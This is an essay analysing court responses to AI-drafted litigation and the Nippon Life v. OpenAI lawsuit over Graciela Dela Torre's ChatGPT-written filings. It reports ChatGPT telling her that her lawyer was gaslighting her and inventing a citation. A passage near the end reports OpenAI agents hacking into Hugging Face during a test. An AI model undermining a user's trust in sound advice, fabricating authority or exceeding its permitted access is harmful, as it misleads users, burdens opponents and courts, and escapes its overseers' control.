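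A court could use a detector to look for undisclosed AI text, but detectors miss some AI text and flag some human writing. People flagged by mistake would have to defend themselves against an accusation of breaking a court rule.

Honest labels also become less useful as AI spreads. Arbel compares them to a disclosure that someone used a search engine. In Santa Clara County, 72% of self-represented complaints already show signs of AI drafting. If all of those carried a label, the labels would hardly help a judge decide which complaints to read closely.

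The certificate in which litigants promise to check citations is worth retaining as a warning to first-time litigants, especially if it links to a free lookup tool. It would work just as well if everyone had to sign it, whether or not they had used AI.

### Limits on length, number and electronic filing

Courts can easily enforce length limits, such as the 13,000 words that federal appeals courts ordinarily allow for a main brief. Arbel considers such limits crude because not everyone has the time or skill to write briefly, and easy to evade because AI is good at summarizing. But AI's ability to summarize largely solves the first problem, since a chatbot can shorten a brief for someone who couldn't do it alone. The bigger weakness is that a person can split one 200-page document into ten short ones.

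A court could limit how many undecided motions each side may have at once. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life (2026) counts 44 motions and similar requests that Graciela Dela Torre filed in one case in just under a year. If she had been allowed only one pending at a time, and the judge had taken four weeks to decide each, she could have filed about 13. A judge can already order something like this in a particular case. A general rule would need exceptions for emergencies, and it would be unfair in a court that takes six months to rule, because one routine motion could block all of a party's others. Court-wide limits of this kind are much harder to find than disclosure rules, so there is little experience with them.

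Courts can also restrict electronic filing. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, people without lawyers must file on paper unless a court order or local rule allows them to file electronically. If printing costs 10 cents a page and postage costs $10, a 20-page motion costs $12 to file, and 44 of them cost $528. A fee waiver doesn't cover that cost, and an AI agent can't submit 20 documents a day unless somebody prints them or pays a mailing service.

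Paper filing also burdens the court, because the clerk's staff must scan every page, and it is hard on people who are disabled or live far away. Arbel cites a study by David Hoffman and Anton Strezhnev, which found that longer trips to court cause evictions, so small practical obstacles can decide cases. A court could reduce the harm by letting everyone file online at first and requiring paper only after, say, the tenth motion in a case.

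### Stricter pleading

Another option is to require more detailed facts in a complaint. Federal rules already do this for fraud, which a plaintiff must describe "with particularity". Extending that standard to ordinary cases would require a new law, a Supreme Court decision, or a change in the rules, which normally takes about three years.

A stricter standard would remove good claims along with bad ones. Suppose 30 of 100 complaints are good, and judges now dismiss five of those and 50 of the bad ones. If a stricter standard led them to dismiss 12 good complaints and 58 bad ones, the court would have 15 fewer cases, but seven of those would have been good. The real proportions could be better or worse. Workers with discrimination claims would be at particular risk, since the employer often holds the documents that would show why it fired them.

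AI makes the trade-off worse. Arbel points out that a chatbot asked to write a discrimination complaint may invent convincing facts. A careless plaintiff who files them could pass a test that an honest one fails for lack of evidence.

Requiring plaintiffs to swear that the facts in their complaint are true would address this more directly. Most federal complaints need only a signature. An oath would give people a reason to take out details they don't recognize, though it wouldn't make a complaint quicker to read. It would target the harm better than Georgia's certificate, which people have to file only if they admit to using AI.

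### How Dela Torre's settlement came apart

None of these rules affects the companies whose products write the filings. Nippon Life is suing to hold one of them liable. The following account comes mostly from its complaint, so everything except the court rulings is an allegation.

Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer. The insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped paying in 2021. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. She took a payment, gave up any further claims over the policy, and agreed to a dismissal that would prevent her from suing over it again.

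On January 3, 2025, she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied four days later that nobody had made the errors she described and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, arguing that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

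The docket grew by 41 entries in ten days, from entry 53 on February 3 to entry 94 on February 13, according to the entry numbers in Nippon Life's complaint. That count includes the court's own entries. An average self-represented case has about 23 entries in its first 180 days. The judge denied the motion on February 13, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

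She had sued another insurer the day before that ruling, according to the National Law Review, and in March she added Nippon Life to the new case. One of her filings in that case cited *Carr v. Gateway*, which doesn't exist. When someone at Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it produced a summary and the same false citation. After the company's lawyer got extra time because he had been injured in an accident, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries.

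The complaint lists nearly 90 documents from Dela Torre across the two cases, more than most press accounts report. Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per document.

### What Nippon Life has to prove

Nippon Life sued OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. It makes three claims and wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that would stop OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois.

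The first claim is that OpenAI interfered with a contract by persuading Dela Torre to break the settlement. Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about the contract and intentionally induced the breach. It argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre had described the settlement to ChatGPT. The dates make inducement harder to show, because by Nippon Life's own account she wanted to undo the settlement four days before she consulted the chatbot. ChatGPT may have made it possible for her to act on that wish, but that isn't quite the same as giving her the idea.

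The second claim is that OpenAI helped her abuse the legal process. It requires showing that she filed papers for an improper purpose, such as revenge, and that OpenAI knowingly took part.

The third claim is unlicensed practice of law. An Illinois statute bars any "person" from practicing law without a license, and the state's courts have defined practice broadly enough to include preparing court papers and giving legal advice. People may represent themselves, but a friend without a license can't represent them. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that another Illinois statute has specifically banned corporations from providing legal services since 1917. That statute seems to fit OpenAI much better, but Nippon Life didn't use it. If this claim fails, another plaintiff might therefore still be able to sue under the 1917 statute.

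The purpose of these laws also makes Nippon Life an awkward plaintiff. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the licensing rule protected litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", as Kalish recounts. The litigant here is Dela Torre, who has not complained and has described ChatGPT as a tool designed for people like her.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were proper. OpenAI added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

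Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while calling it a machine that predicts words. I don't think those positions conflict, because a law book also helps people and has no intentions. But ChatGPT, unlike a law book, can read a letter from someone's lawyer and tell them that the lawyer is manipulating them, and OpenAI's defense is weakest there.

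OpenAI describes ChatGPT much as Nippon Life's complaint does, as a system that predicts a suitable sequence of words, but the two companies disagree about whose knowledge and intent count. Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is the defendant and that a company is responsible for its product. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because the company monitors chats.

In August, Nippon Life asked to file another brief, according to Mealey's *Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent* (2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal. Nippon Life says this shows that OpenAI's models can have intentions. The comparison is weak, because the behavior of agents pursuing a goal during a test is little evidence of what a chatbot was doing when it answered Dela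 Torre in early 2025.

The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on October 9, 2026, and no ruling on the motion to dismiss seems to have appeared since.

### Chatbots that pose as lawyers

State legislators are trying a narrower approach. When Nippon Life sued, New York was considering a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

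Such a law could help someone who was misled into thinking that a lawyer had checked their case. It wouldn't have changed much for Dela Torre, who knew she was using a chatbot. Letting users sue also doesn't help their opponents, who bear most of the harm in a case like hers. If a company can comply by adding a notice that its chatbot isn't a lawyer, the chatbot can keep drafting motions.

According to Nippon Life, on October 29, 2025, OpenAI changed its terms of use to bar people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The change gave OpenAI a better defense against future claims, but terms of use affect what a chatbot writes only if the company also changes the chatbot.

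### Whether liability would take help away

The strongest objection to holding chatbot makers liable is that they would stop answering legal questions. People with lawyers would lose little, but low-income Americans already do not get enough help with most of their serious legal problems. A tenant with three days to answer an eviction notice might be told only to consult an attorney. The injunction Nippon Life wants could have this effect across Illinois, because it would bar OpenAI from practicing law there, and the state counts giving legal advice as practicing law.

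How far companies would pull back depends on how much they owe and how often. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a chatbot about the law costs an opponent $300,000. Compensation would average $3 per person, which a company could easily afford. At one in 1,000, the average would be $300, more than a year of a $20 monthly subscription. Adding $10 million in punitive damages to each case would raise the average to $103 even at the lower rate. A company facing average costs that high would probably refuse to help with legal questions.

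Limiting liability to bad design would answer this objection. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Dela Torre's case belongs under product liability law, because the underlying failure was in ChatGPT's design rather than in an invented citation. On that view, a company wouldn't be liable merely because its chatbot explained the law or drafted a motion. It might be liable if the chatbot encouraged a person to distrust sound advice, or kept producing motions after being told that a judge had closed the case. A better-designed chatbot could have given Dela Torre more useful help by explaining that a signed release and a final dismissal usually end a dispute, describing the rare exceptions, and suggesting a second opinion from another lawyer.

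I find that reply persuasive, but the line is hard to draw. Some settled cases deserve reopening, for instance when the other side committed fraud, and a company that fears liability may train its chatbot to discourage those too. A person can also describe the facts selectively or switch to a downloadable model that no company monitors. Arbel expects legal pressure may lead AI companies to limit what their models produce, but doubts that this would spare the courts.

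### The three questions applied to each proposal

The table takes the questions used earlier for existing controls and applies them to these proposals.

| Proposal | Before or after reading | One filing or future filings | Who bears the cost of a further filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing or certifying AI use | After | One filing | The court and the opponent; the filer adds a few lines |
| Length limit | Before | One filing | The court and the opponent, for whatever fits the limit |
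| Cap on undecided motions | Before | Future motions in the case | The filer, who has to wait |
| Paper filing | Before | One filing | The filer for printing and postage; the court for scanning |
| Stricter pleading | After | One filing | The court, and often the opponent |
| Sworn facts | After, plus any deterrent effect | One filing | The court and the opponent; the filer if a lie comes out |
| Liability for chatbot makers | Before, if they change the product | Future filings by all their users | The company, then users through higher prices or less help |
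| Ban on posing as a lawyer | Before, if it stops someone from being misled | Future filings by those users | The company, though a notice costs it almost nothing |

A cap on undecided motions looks like the best of these for cases like Dela Torre's. It works even when the filer has a free chatbot and a fee waiver, and nobody has to decide whether AI wrote anything. But it would do nothing about new lawsuits. Of the rules courts can adopt themselves, only paper filing adds a cost to a first complaint before anyone reads it, and that $12 won't stop many people willing to pay $411.
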